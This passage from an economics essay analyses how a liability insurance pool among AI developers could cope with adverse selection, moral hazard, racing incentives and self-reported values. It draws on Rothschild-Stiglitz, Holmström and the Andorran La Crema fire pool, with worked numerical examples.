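The menu may not survive competition either. The problem doesn't arise with two safer and two riskier developers, but it can with nine safer developers and one riskier one. A pool that gave all ten full cover would charge each $240 million, and the safer developers would accept. But a rival could offer $18 billion of cover for $200 million. The safer developers would prefer this, while the riskier one would stay because it is more likely to need the missing $2 billion of cover. The rival would collect $200 million from each customer against expected claims of $180 million. The original pool would be left with only the riskier developer, whose expected claims of $600 million exceed its $240 million premium.

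Rothschild and Stiglitz argue that a single contract for everybody can't last because a rival can always attract the safer customers with slightly less cover at a slightly lower price.

Suppose the ten developers have settled on the menu, which gives each safer one an equivalent cost of $236 million. A rival could offer each developer $13.3 billion of cover for about $160 million, and would break even if all ten accepted. They would accept, because the offer lowers a safer developer's equivalent cost to $233 million and the riskier one's from $600 million to $379 million. This common contract therefore displaces the menu, but another rival can then displace that contract in turn, so no set of offers is stable.

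In the example, this happens when fewer than about 11 percent of developers are riskier. If a rival can offer two contracts and use profits from safer developers to subsidise riskier ones, it can upset the menu whenever the share is below about 16 percent. This is because safer developers give up cover to separate themselves from riskier ones, and when there are few riskier developers, it is cheaper to subsidise them. Rothschild and Stiglitz also report that an equilibrium never exists with a continuous range of probabilities, which is surely closer to reality than two types.

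Economists use "unravelling" both for this instability and for the departures described earlier, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970 using the market for used cars. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, shows that the two kinds can't happen together. When Akerlof's kind is complete, no gains from trade are left. Rothschild and Stiglitz's kind requires such gains, and when it occurs, the usual definition of competitive equilibrium cannot describe how the market would share them. In the four-developer example, the two riskier members always gain from buying cover at their fair price, so Akerlof's unravelling can't be complete.

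It is unclear how much of this applies to a handful of AI companies. A safer developer would gain only $3 million a year by leaving the menu, which is trivial for a company worth $40 billion and surely less than the cost of setting up a rival pool. The single price of $400 million is more likely to drive a safer developer away, because it is $124 million more than such a developer will pay.

### What a mutual can do differently

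The insurers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model fix their prices in advance, but a mutual can settle up with its members afterwards. Rothschild and Stiglitz suggested that policies whose true price is set only at the end of the year, through a dividend, might reflect the insurer's uncertainty about who would buy them.

Smith and Stutzer (1990), in *Adverse Selection, Aggregate Uncertainty, and the Role for Mutual Insurance Contracts*, added a risk that insurers can't diversify away, such as a year that is bad for everyone. In every equilibrium of their model, some customers buy ordinary policies, while others buy from a mutual and share this risk with it. The safer customers choose the mutual and, by accepting a share of its risk, signal that their own is low.

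This works much like a retention. Suppose a policy pays only part of each claim when the whole group has had a bad year. The shortfall affects only members with a claim, and a riskier developer is three times as likely to have one. A discount that compensates a safer developer for the shortfall may therefore be too small to attract a riskier one. Smith and Stutzer give some empirical support for their prediction. Their separate paper, *Adverse Selection and Financial Mutuals* (Smith and Stutzer, 1990), applies the same idea to the Farm Credit System, a network of American lenders owned by the farmers who borrow from them.

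AI developers would have trouble sending this signal. Joining a mutual is informative only if riskier developers can buy cover elsewhere, and at present nobody will sell them $20 billion of cover at a fixed price. If a mutual is the only source of cover, safe and risky developers will both want to join it, so membership won't distinguish them. There may still be other reasons to share the common risk. Doherty and Schlesinger find that policies of this type do better than fixed-premium ones when the uncertainty about customers' loss probabilities is correlated, as it probably is for developers that build similar systems.

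The size of a mutual can also separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Ligon and Thistle (2005), in *The Formation of Mutual Insurers in Markets with Adverse Selection*, set out to explain why many mutuals are small even though small pools spread risk less well. In their model, low-risk customers may strictly prefer a small mutual to conventional insurance, and private information limits how large that mutual can grow. Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-sharing with self-insurance*, summarise the model as showing that, under certain conditions, high-risk customers form large mutuals and low-risk customers form small ones.

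The two safer developers could do this by forming their own mutual without reinsurance. Each would then have an expected cost of $200 million, compared with $400 million if all four developers split losses equally, also without reinsurance. Each safer developer's standard deviation would be almost the same, at $1.41 billion instead of $1.40 billion. One accident would cost each of them $10 billion, twice as much as in the larger pool, but exactly one accident would happen in about 2 percent of years instead of 7.6 percent.

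| Arrangement | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | $276 million | $823 million |
| All four, full cover at one price | $400 million | $400 million |
| All four, equal sharing without reinsurance | $427 million | $427 million |
| Menu of two contracts | $236 million | $600 million |
| Two mutuals, one for each type | $230 million | $689 million |
| Full cover at each type's fair price | $200 million | $600 million |

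*Equivalent yearly cost to each developer, with logarithmic utility.*

The safer pair does slightly better than it would with the menu. But the table assumes that the two safer developers can find each other, and keeping the pool small would not by itself keep out a riskier developer posing as a safer one. A riskier developer that took one of the two places would have an equivalent cost of $459 million, well below the $600 million it would pay for full cover. To deter this, the partners would have to share less, with each paying at most about $5.4 billion of the other's $20 billion loss. That would raise a safer developer's equivalent cost to $239 million, about the same as with the menu. A small mutual therefore beats the menu here only if its members can check each other's safety. Two companies might manage that more easily than ten, but they would still have to open their files to a competitor.

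Picard (2009), in *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle*, uses the mutual form to solve the problem of instability. In his model, insurers can offer policies that pay customers a dividend after a profit and charge them more after a loss. An equilibrium then always exists, and in it safer customers may subsidise riskier ones.

The example of the ten developers shows why. When the rival offered $18 billion of cover for $200 million, the riskier developer stayed in the pool because its terms there didn't change. Suppose instead that the pool adjusts contributions according to who remains. Once the nine safer developers leave, the riskier one must pay the full $600 million for its own risk. The rival's offer, which for this developer is equivalent to a cost of $262 million, is now much better, so it leaves too. With all ten as customers, the rival has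 expected claims of $216 million per policy but collects only $200 million, so a rival that foresees this won't make the offer.

In Picard's model the threat of an extra call is enough, so the pool may never have to make one. He predicts that mutuals will be common where safer customers subsidise riskier ones, and notes that mutuals had 24 percent of the world insurance market at the end of 2006. Prescott (2015), in *Equilibrium with Mutual Organizations in Adverse Selection Economies*, also finds that an equilibrium exists and is optimal when the model allows mutual organisations.

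Picard's result helps the original four developers less. In his equilibrium, safer customers subsidize riskier ones only when the riskier ones are few enough that the safer ones gain from doing so, which in the example means below about 16 percent of customers. Half of the four developers are riskier, so his equilibrium is the same menu as before, and the safer members still have only 26 percent of their loss covered. He also assumes a large population, so that average claims are predictable. A pool of four or ten developers would have to call on its members for money after accidents, and some might be unable to pay.

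### Would developers really select against the pool?

All of this assumes that developers can judge their own risk, at least roughly, and act on it. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their analysis still holds when customers only have estimates, provided the estimates are right on average. A safety team that thinks its company's risk is "about 3 percent" can select against a pool as well as one that knows the exact figure.

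Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, argues that courts and scholars have exaggerated the threat of adverse selection. His main point is that it requires customers to predict their risk better than their insurers do, and having more information doesn't guarantee this. He cites a survey of 136 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 47 percent of the studies, the two were about equal in another 47 percent, and the experts were more accurate in 6 percent, even though they usually had more information. People are also poor judges of their own risk. In one survey, 46 percent of American drivers put themselves among the safest fifth.

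Siegelman also finds little evidence of markets collapsing. Many early Canadian life insurance mutuals that charged all members the same whatever their age were financially sound as late as the 1920s, although the usual story is that the young left such societies and they failed. The best-documented collapse that Siegelman found was of a health plan at Harvard University. After Harvard changed how it subsidised its plans, the most generous one became much more expensive than the others. Younger and healthier employees left, enrolment fell by about 75 percent in three years, premiums rose nearly fivefold and the plan closed. Almost everyone, though, was choosing between kinds of cover rather than deciding whether to be insured.

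These are good reasons to doubt that a pool of AI developers must collapse, but several of them apply weakly here. The formulas did well because researchers had many past cases to fit them to, and nobody has a record of $20 billion AI accidents. An insurer of AI developers would have to rely on judgement too, with less information than the developers have. Siegelman also cites research finding that life insurance buyers react sluggishly to prices, but a company deciding whether to pay $400 million a year would presumably study the price more carefully. The Harvard case may also be a closer parallel than he would accept, because a developer rich enough to cover its own losses has a close alternative to the pool, as Harvard's employees did in their other plans.

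His other argument, a more serious problem for the standard account, is that careful people may both take more precautions and buy more insurance, which would make lower-risk people the keener customers. Siegelman calls this propitious selection, and others call it advantageous selection. He describes a study of nursing home insurance in which people knew something about their risk that insurers didn't, and the riskier ones bought more cover because of it. But cautious people also bought more and were less likely to need care, and the two effects cancelled out.

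Whether riskier people buy more insurance varies by market. *Ambiguity Aversion in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Peter, Richter and Thistle, 2017) reviews studies that found they buy more cover in annuities and employer health plans and less in life insurance, and that found no relationship between risk and cover among beginning French drivers. These studies are mostly of individuals insuring their health, lives and cars, so we can't infer from them how a few large companies would behave when insuring against damages they might owe to others.

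Riskier AI developers could plausibly buy either more or less cover than safer ones. Peter and colleagues describe a model in which people who underestimate their risk take fewer precautions, which makes them riskier, and also choose less cover. Suppose a riskier developer wrongly believes that its chance of an accident is 0.5 percent. It would pay at most $138 million for full cover, so it would refuse even the safer developers' fair price of $200 million. If both riskier developers thought this way, they would stay out of the pool, and the two safer ones could have full cover for $200 million each.

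If the developers most likely to cause a disaster stayed out, the pool would benefit but the public would not. Those developers would have no cover, and if they were judgment-proof, their victims would go partly unpaid. A pool with careful members and low claims can look healthy because the dangerous companies never joined.

Being unsure of their own risk could also keep safer developers in a pool. Peter and colleagues model people who dislike not knowing the probability of a loss and so act as if they were more averse to risk. A safer developer with a strong enough dislike of this uncertainty might accept the $400 million price, but it would have to be willing to pay twice its expected loss, and under logarithmic utility it is willing to pay only 1.38 times. The same paper finds that, when each type pays a fair price, riskier customers still buy more cover despite this uncertainty, as they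 usually do.

### Making membership compulsory

A law or licence condition that required every developer to join would stop developers from leaving, whichever kind of selection was causing it. It would keep the safer members in the pool and bring in the overconfident developers. All four would have full cover for $400 million each, and the pool would pay their victims. No menu can match this, because a menu has to leave the safer developers mostly uninsured.

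Mandatory coverage has precedents. Siegelman describes a 1973 Massachusetts law that made health insurers include mental health benefits, because legislators believed that people at low risk weren't buying them. Oregon required its lawyers to buy malpractice insurance from a fund run by the state bar. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1989, reasoning that private insurers would otherwise take the better lawyers and the fund would have to charge the rest more than many of them could pay. Siegelman thinks the court was too quick to assume that the fund would collapse without the rule. The Oregon fund is still the closer model for AI, because it covers professionals' liability to others.

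Under compulsory cover, however, each safer developer still pays a $200 million subsidy. Compared with having no cover, a safer developer is $124 million a year worse off and a riskier one is $423 million better off. The riskier developers gain enough to compensate the safer ones and still be better off, but arranging this would require finding out which developers are riskier, which was the original problem. Full compulsory cover also removes a source of evidence, because members can't reveal their risk through their choice of contract.

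A smaller compulsory layer would shrink the subsidy. If every developer had to buy $5 billion of cover at the average price, each would pay $100 million, and the safer ones would overpay by $50 million. The value of the protection would offset most of that, leaving a safer developer about $11 million a year worse off than with no cover. A riskier one would still gain about $163 million. But $15 billion of each loss would remain uninsured unless the developers bought more cover voluntarily.

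Membership could also be tied to something developers want. In a 1978 case on pension contributions, which Siegelman discusses, the US Supreme Court doubted that men would leave a plan whose contributions did not reflect women's longer lives, because an employee could leave the plan only by leaving the job. By the same reasoning, a safer developer would choose to stay in the $400 million pool if membership brought it other benefits worth at least $124 million a year, though it would still be paying for its rivals' accidents. To charge members closer to their own risk, a pool needs an estimate of that risk, which could come from members' own reports, as in an Andorran fire pool, or from surveys of outside experts.

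## The same pool when members cannot see each other's safety work

So far each developer's risk has been fixed, but a developer can also lower its risk by spending on safety. Suppose a riskier developer can cut its annual chance of a $20 billion loss from 3 to 1 percent with a safety programme that costs $250 million a year. If it bears its losses alone, the programme saves it 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million a year in expected losses, so it buys the programme and comes out $150 million a year ahead.

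In a pool of four that splits every loss equally, the developer's own accident costs it only $5 billion. The programme would now save it $100 million a year but still cost $250 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. The other three members would have gained $100 million each, so the pool as a whole is $150 million a year worse off than if the developer had bought the programme.

Allowing for risk aversion doesn't change the decision. With the constant risk tolerance of $20 billion used earlier, the programme is worth $664 million to a developer on its own but only $113 million to the same developer in the pool, which is less than its $250 million cost. If all four developers had a 3 percent risk, each would gain $150 million if they all bought the programme. But none of them would buy it, because each developer's own purchase would save it only $100 million.

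### Why no way of dividing the losses fixes this

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the general form of this problem. Each member of a team chooses how hard to work, and the members can observe only the team's joint output. No rule that divides the whole output among the members gives all of them a full incentive to work.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ member i's effort, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort to the member, and sᵢ(x) what the member receives. The team does best if each member works until a little more effort would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

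∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

The member, however, stops where its own reward matches the cost:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so every member must receive a full extra dollar for each dollar added to output. But budget balance means that the payments add up to x, so the sᵢ′ add up to 1 and can't all equal 1 if the team has more than one member. With equal sharing among four, each sᵢ′ is a quarter, so the developer keeps $100 million of the $400 million saving.

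That argument covers only smooth rules, but Border's full proof also covers rules with sudden penalties. Suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Nobody knows which member caused the shortfall, so the rule has to deter all of them by cutting each one's pay by about ε. In a team of four the cuts must total about 4ε, but budget balance allows total cuts of only ε.

In Borch's theory of risk sharing, an efficient rule makes payments depend only on the total loss. Holmström's result applies to such rules, so the best way to spread the developers' risk can't also give them all a full incentive to reduce it.

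A pool of AI developers usually has more information than Holmström's team, because it can see which developer had the accident. It could restore full incentives by making each developer pay for its own accidents, but then the developers would no longer share losses. For them, Holmström's impossibility result therefore becomes a trade-off between spreading risk and encouraging care.

More detailed measurement also helps. *Joint Production in Teams* considers a team of n members with several separate measures of output. A budget-balanced rule can then generally achieve efficiency if the number of measures exceeds the total number of things the members choose, divided by n − 1. Four developers that each make one choice would need two measures. If each chose its spending on security, testing and monitoring separately, they would need five. Accident records would be poor measures because 92 percent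 of years in the original pool have no accident, so a year without one is very weak evidence of anyone's care. The pool would have to measure something more frequent, such as minor incidents.

### Bringing in an outside party

Holmström's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it doesn't, and the team gives up whatever is left over.

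In a version for the four developers, each would pay $20 billion whenever any of them has an accident. The victims would receive $20 billion and the outsider would keep $60 billion. The safety programme would then save each riskier developer the full $400 million, so both would buy it. Expected losses would fall to $800 million a year. The outsider would expect to keep $2.4 billion a year, which it could return in advance by paying each developer $600 million.

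This gives everyone the right incentive but removes the reason for having a pool. Each developer would lose $20 billion in about 4 percent of years, compared with 1 percent if it stayed outside and ran the programme. The standard deviation of its yearly cost would be $3.98 billion, twice what it would be alone. The outsider would make $60 billion from an accident, enough to bribe a developer into having one. The commitment is also fragile. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of notes on his later work, points out that such a scheme is not renegotiation-proof, because after a bad result the members would rather keep the money than give it up.

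A much simpler option is for an outsider to pay slightly more than $150 million towards the programme, so that the developer pays slightly less than the $100 million it saves. Someone has to verify that the programme is real. But if anyone can verify it, the other three members have a reason to pay the $150 million themselves, since they gain $300 million between them.

### A developer with only $5 billion to lose

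The comparison so far assumes that a developer outside the pool would pay its damages in full, but many developers couldn't. A developer with only $5 billion can lose at most that much in a $20 billion accident, so the programme saves it just $100 million a year even without a pool. Being judgment-proof has already removed three-quarters of its incentive, and pooling doesn't weaken it any further.

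| Developer's wealth | Yearly saving alone | Yearly saving in the pool | Buys the $250 million programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Never |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million | Never |
| $15 billion | $300 million | $100 million | Only outside the pool |
| $20 billion or more | $400 million | $100 million | Only outside the pool |

Pooling changes the decision only for developers worth more than $12.5 billion. The size of the accident matters just as much. In a $1 trillion disaster, a quarter share would be $250 billion, so a developer worth $131 billion would lose everything with or without the pool.

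For the $5 billion developer, the pool does change who bears the other $15 billion. Three other companies bear it instead of the victims. Most victims don't know they are at risk, whereas the companies have their own safety teams and a strong reason to ask questions. One proposal for AI would have peers pay only after the responsible developer's own money has run out, which keeps this advantage without relieving any developer of a loss it could have paid.

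But the poor developer has little reason to join. With a 3 percent risk, its expected cost is $150 million a year outside the pool and nearly $400 million inside it. It would probably join only if the law or its customers required it to.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that being judgment-proof makes companies less careful, and that compulsory insurance can help. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) He adds that care effectively costs less for a company that might go bankrupt, because money it doesn't spend on care could go to claimants anyway, but this matters little when accidents are very rare. More importantly, the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, companies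 that mainly fear bankruptcy from liability may take more care than is efficient, while those that mainly fear running out of money for ordinary business reasons take less care than their limited assets alone would predict.

A developer with $5 billion in the bank and excellent prospects may behave as if it had far more to lose, while one that is burning through its cash and needs a successful release to survive may behave as if it had less.

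### Larger retentions

A retention is the most direct way to give a rich developer back its incentive. Let a developer bear R billion dollars of its own accident before the four split the rest equally. Its own accident then costs it 5 + 0.75R, and it buys the programme if

0.02 × (5 + 0.75R) ≥ 0.25,

which requires R to be at least 10. With a retention of $10 billion, a developer pays $12.5 billion for its own accident and $2.5 billion for anyone else's.

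This is a large retention, but the pool remains useful. If both riskier developers buy the programme, so that all four have a 1 percent risk, each member's standard deviation is $1.32 billion. At the same risk, it would be $1.00 billion with equal sharing and $1.99 billion with no sharing. The retention therefore removes about a third of the benefit of pooling. Each member's standard deviation is still lower than the $1.40 billion in the original pool, because there are fewer accidents to share.

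The menu of contracts that separated safer developers from riskier ones also encourages care. Under the cheap contract, a developer bears $14.72 billion of its own loss. A riskier developer would take this contract and buy the programme, because its equivalent cost would then be $486 million a year, compared with $600 million for full cover. It would also keep the programme going, since dropping it would bring its cost back to $600 million.

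The limit on all retentions is what the member can pay. A $10 billion retention means nothing to a developer worth $5 billion.

### Refusing claims and expelling members

The pool could instead cover losses in full but make the programme a condition of cover. If it finds after an accident that the developer never ran the programme, it refuses to pay and the developer bears the whole $20 billion. If the pool discovers a fraction z of breaches, a developer without the programme expects to pay 0.03 × (5 + 15z) for its own accidents. One with the programme expects to pay 0.01 × 5, plus 0.25 for the programme itself. Running the programme is therefore no more expensive than skipping it if z is at least one-third, a rate that investigators looking into a $20 billion accident could plausibly achieve.

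Refusing to pay when a developer has broken its safety promises costs the pool little, but it may leave victims uncompensated if the developer can't pay. The other members would also save $15 billion by finding a breach, so one could expect long disputes over whether the developer had kept its promises.

A pool can punish a breach by expelling the member before any accident happens. Barigozzi and colleagues model a pool whose members can agree on a common level of care and punish anyone who falls short. In their model, care reduces the size of a loss instead of its probability. Cooperation can last if members deal with each other repeatedly and the pool is small enough, which suits an industry with a handful of leading developers.

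The more a member values the pool, the more expulsion would hurt it. Suppose all four developers run the programme and have a risk tolerance of $20 billion. Leaving the pool would raise a developer's equivalent cost from $227 million to $341 million a year, a loss of $114 million. Skipping the programme for a year would gain it $137 million. If it discounts the future at 10 percent a year, permanent expulsion would cost it about $1.1 billion, so the pool has to catch only about one breach in eight to deter skipping. If every member had a tolerance of $100 billion, expulsion would cost each one $16 million a year, and the pool would have to catch more than nine breaches in ten. The threat is weakest against the richest developers, who need the pool least. Expulsion also leaves the public exposed to a careless developer that no longer has any cover.

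### Charging less for verified safety

If the pool can verify the programme, fair contributions solve the incentive problem without any retention. When one riskier developer buys the programme, each member's share of expected losses falls from $400 million to $300 million a year. That developer used to make side payments of $200 million a year to the safer members, and now it receives $100 million a year from the remaining riskier one. In total it saves $400 million a year, as much as it would alone, and it still bears only a quarter of the loss from any accident.

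Verification is the weak point. Suppose the developer could spend $50 million on a sham programme that looks real but leaves its risk at 3 percent. If the sham fools the pool with probability q, the developer's expected gain is 300q − 50 million dollars, compared with 150 million from a real programme. The sham is more profitable only if q is above two-thirds, so an audit that catches at least a third of shams removes the incentive to cheat, even without a penalty. A penalty would lower the catch rate needed. This assumes the auditors know what a real programme looks like. Trout notes that critics accuse insurers of encouraging box-ticking and even the hiding of information, and the science of AI safety is young enough that auditors could reward the wrong things in good faith.

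The pool may need only a ranking of its members' safety efforts. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can achieve efficient effort while paying out everything it produces if a contract can refer to such a ranking. The developers could agree that whoever comes last pays a surcharge, split equally among the other three. A developer that avoids last place would then avoid the surcharge and receive a third of what the last developer pays. Since the programme already saves its buyer $100 million, a surcharge of $112.5 million is enough to make it worth buying if it is certain to get the developer out of last place. If it improves the odds by only 50 percentage points, the surcharge has to be $225 million. However, one developer always has to pay the surcharge, even in a year when all four have been careful.

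The American factory mutuals started with verified precautions. Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, installed fire doors and sprinklers. According to Hagley, insurers were raising rates for every mill in 1835 whatever its record, and Allen's insurer refused him a discount. He and other owners who had taken similar precautions set up their own mutual. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* recounts that it insured only well-protected mills, charged them less and had fewer losses. FM, the company that grew out of the mutual, gives much the same account in *Our history*, though it has an interest in a favorable one. The lower losses don't prove that the mutual made anyone more careful, because it admitted only owners who were already careful. But the prospect of admission did give other owners a reason to install fire doors. Fire doors are also easier for an inspector to check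 than the safeguards on an AI model.

Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, use the history of insurance to argue that mutuals formed as an efficient response to moral hazard and to risks that affect everyone at once. Customers who share in the insurer's results keep some reason to take care. In the four-developer pool, equal sharing preserves $100 million of the incentive to buy the programme, while full cover at a fixed price would preserve none. With a hundred members the figure would be $4 million, so this explanation works best for small mutuals.

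This explanation also accounts for policies that share an insurer's results better than it accounts for mutual companies, because a shareholder-owned insurer could sell such policies too. Friesen (2007), in *On the Lack of Participating Policy Usage by Stock Insurance Companies*, cites one sample in which 83 percent of shareholder-owned insurers sold none, and notes that Smith and Stutzer acknowledged that nobody had formally explained why. Friesen argues that shareholders would bear part of the losses without keeping the profits, so they would have to charge more than a mutual does.

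### When peers help and when they make things worse

Members of a pool may know things about each other that an insurer doesn't. In *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, Arnott and Stiglitz (1991) find that informal help between family and friends, which the insurer can't see, improves on ordinary insurance if they can observe each other's care perfectly, but is harmful if they know no more than the insurer.

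The same harm can arise among the developers. Suppose an outside insurer makes each developer bear $12.5 billion of its own accident, just enough to get it to buy the programme. The four then privately agree to split that amount. Each now bears only $3.125 billion of its own accident, so the programme cuts its expected loss by only $63 million, and it stops buying the programme. The insurer is then covering 3 percent risks at a price meant for 1 percent risks, and will have to charge more or withdraw. If the developers could see each other's safety work, they could instead make the programme a condition of their private agreement, and everyone would gain.

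AI developers fall between these cases. Their engineers can judge a rival's safety work better than almost anyone else, but the rival won't willingly show it to them. Shared membership doesn't guarantee effective checks either. In *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System*, Guinnane and Streb examined the mutuals through which German miners insured each other between 1867 and 1914. Sick pay tempted miners to feign illness, and the mutuals' controls were "at best imperfect".

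Monitoring is also a team problem. If properly checking one developer cost $150 million a year and secured a safety programme worth $100 million to each of the other three, they would gain $300 million together, but none would do the checking alone. The pool would have to pay an inspector out of common funds, as American nuclear operators do through a body that inspects all of them.

### Liability in a race

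The developers in this pool also compete with each other, so safety work may lose them profits on top of its price. If the programme delayed a release and lost the developer $200 million in profits, its total cost would be $450 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it even outside the pool. Trout argues that fairly priced insurance wouldn't by itself remove this competitive pressure, though an insurer that enforces safety rules could set a minimum standard for everyone.

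Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the extreme case, in which two players race to deploy a very powerful AI system. The leader pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability π. The follower gets a share S of the prize. If the system is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
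follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the threshold for deployment is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

However bad the catastrophe is, it doesn't make either player wait. Tan then adds a liability M that only the leader pays if its system is unsafe. This doesn't cancel, and it raises the threshold to

V = (I + (1 − π)M) / ((1 − 2S)π).

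If the follower gets nothing, a liability of 2D makes the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together.

Tan does not model a pool, so what follows is an inference from these equations. Suppose the rivals split M equally. The leader and the follower now owe the same amount after an accident, the liability cancels just as the catastrophe did, and the threshold falls back to where it was without any liability. If the leader first bears a retention R, the difference between their payments is exactly R, whatever the number of rivals. So only the retention raises the threshold:

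V = (I + (1 − π)R) / ((1 − 2S)π).

With a deployment cost of $10 billion, a 3 percent chance of disaster and no prize for coming second, the threshold is $10.3 billion without liability and $10.9 billion if the leader alone is liable for $20 billion. Splitting that liability equally among the rivals brings the threshold back to $10.3 billion, or to $10.6 billion with a $10 billion retention. None of these thresholds would deter a developer that expected a prize of hundreds of billions. Equal sharing therefore removes a deterrent that was already small, and Tan concedes that a leader might consider even a large penalty worth paying.

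The model's assumptions are also restrictive. Several developers now sell competing models at the same time, so coming second is worth something, and giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the threshold in the model. Tan also wants the leader to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for any deployment without a safety certificate, whereas in the equation the leader loses it only if the system proves unsafe. Tan's penalty would therefore deter uncertified deployment more strongly than calculated here.

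Fair contributions would avoid the cancellation. If the pool charged the leader the full expected loss from its deployment, (1 − π)M, and the follower nothing, the threshold would be the same as with undivided liability, even though the two developers would still split the actual damages. But the pool would have to estimate how dangerous a new model is before its release, when hardly anyone outside the developer has seen it.

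## An Andorran fire pool that runs on members' own reports

A pool that can't inspect its members can still ask them to report on themselves. Farmers in Canillo, a mountain parish in Andorra, have run a fire insurance pool this way since 1882, when the local priest led the owners of 102 farms to insure each other. *La Crema* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Jackson, 2003), named after the pool, describes its rules and works out when members do best by reporting honestly.

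The members meet once a year, and each announces a value for every building it owns. Nobody appraises the buildings. If one burns down, elected commissioners confirm the loss and the pool pays the owner the announced value. All members, including the owner, share the cost in proportion to their announcements. A higher announcement therefore brings more compensation but also a larger share of everyone else's losses. Members pay only after a fire, so all contributions are retrospective premiums. The pool's records list only 21 losses between 1884 and 1950, and it paid for a burnt barn as recently as 1998.

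La Crema also encourages members to be careful. The commissioners report badly maintained buildings to the assembly, and the rules deny compensation to anyone known to carry wooden torches. A rule from 1928 sets conditions for electric wiring. Neighbours have a reason to watch for carelessness and arson because they would pay for the damage.

Let mᵢ be member i's announcement and M the total of all announcements. If buildings with a total announced value of B burn down, member i's share of the cost is

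(mᵢ/M) × B.

If only member i's property burns, the member receives mᵢ and pays mᵢ²/M, so it gains mᵢ(M − mᵢ)/M from the others. When announcements are honest and every farm is equally likely to burn, contributions are fair. A farm with 2 percent of the total value accounts for 2 percent of the expected losses and pays 2 percent of them.

### Who gains by misreporting

One of the paper's cases has four members. Two own farms worth $10,000 and two own farms worth $30,000 (the currency is added here). Each farm is its owner's entire wealth and has a 1 percent chance of burning in a year, and at most one farm burns. If everyone is honest, each member loses three-eighths of its wealth when a large farm burns and one-eighth when a small one does.

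So the owner of a small farm ends up with $8,750 after their own fire but only $6,250 after a fire at a large farm. They would like to move money from the first situation to the second, and they can do this by announcing a lower value. The owner of a large farm has $18,750 after their own fire and $26,250 after a fire at a small farm, so they would like to move money the other way and gain by announcing a higher value.

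| Farm that burns | Small farm, honest | Small farm announcing $7,992 | Large farm, honest | Large farm announcing $34,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $8,750 | $7,170 | $18,750 | $20,460 |
| The other farm of the same size | $8,750 | $8,980 | $18,750 | $17,730 |
| Either farm of the other size | $6,250 | $6,930 | $26,250 | $25,910 |

*What the owner has left after a fire. Each false announcement is the best one available when the other three members are honest and utility is the square root of wealth.*

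Cabrales and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every member is an equilibrium only if all the properties have the same value. But if the values differ and members have the same constant relative risk aversion (as with square-root or logarithmic utility), only honest reports divide losses efficiently. With constant absolute risk aversion, which earlier gave each developer a fixed fraction of every loss, no set of reports divides losses efficiently unless the values are equal.

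With only two members, the pool can produce absurd results. If one property is worth less than three-quarters of the other, either the owner of the more valuable property reports the highest value the rules allow or neither member takes part.

### Why a village is more honest than a handful of companies

The farmers regard an honest announcement as the only natural one, and the mathematics mostly supports them, because the gain from lying shrinks quickly as a pool grows. The best announcement for a $10,000 farm is $6,000 in a pool of two, $7,992 in a pool of four and $9,925 in a pool of 100. The lie is worth about $10 a year to the owner in the pool of two, a little over $1 in the pool of four and a fifth of a cent in the pool of 100. In a large pool, one farm's fire hardly affects anyone's wealth, so an owner gains little by moving money between one fire and another.

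The paper also shows that in any equilibrium where members take part, no announcement differs from the true value by a proportion greater than 4C/W, where C is the highest value a property could have and W is the total value. In 1929 the largest farm in Canillo made up 2.5 percent of the total. If C is that farm's value, no member would have misstated their property's value by more than about 10 percent.

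In a pool of four developers, the largest must have at least a quarter of the total value, so the limit is at least 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Ten developers would lower it to 40 percent at best. A pool of AI developers also cannot easily copy the village by admitting hundreds of smaller companies, because equal sharing among a hundred members would leave each with very little reason to spend money on safety, and members would find it harder to watch each other.

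Still, members have only a modest incentive to lie about size, even in a pool of four. The owner of the small farm gains a little over $1 a year by lying, compared with about $90 a year from joining. If developers could hide only their size, a pool might reasonably tolerate some false announcements.

### Tying cover to contributions

La Crema uses one number to set both what a member pays and what it receives. In *Voluntary Contributions to a Mutual Insurance Pool*, Lévy-Garboua, Montmarquette and colleagues tested how much this kind of link matters. They recruited 144 people, mostly students, in Lyon and Montreal, who played 50 rounds in groups of 12. In each round, everyone received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Four members of each group, drawn at random, then lost 100 tokens each, and the fund compensated them as far as it could. Covering all the losses required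 an average contribution of 33 tokens.

Half the groups had equal cover, meaning the four losers split the fund equally regardless of how much each had contributed. A person who contributed one more token got back only a quarter of it after a loss and nothing otherwise, so even a very cautious person did best by contributing nothing. In the other groups, each loser's compensation also depended on how much they had contributed relative to the other losers. In theory, those groups could settle on either no contributions or full cover.

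| | Equal cover | Cover tied to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 8.77 tokens | 15.74 tokens |
| Contributions of zero | 53% | 28% |
| Share of losses recovered | 26.3% | 47.2% |

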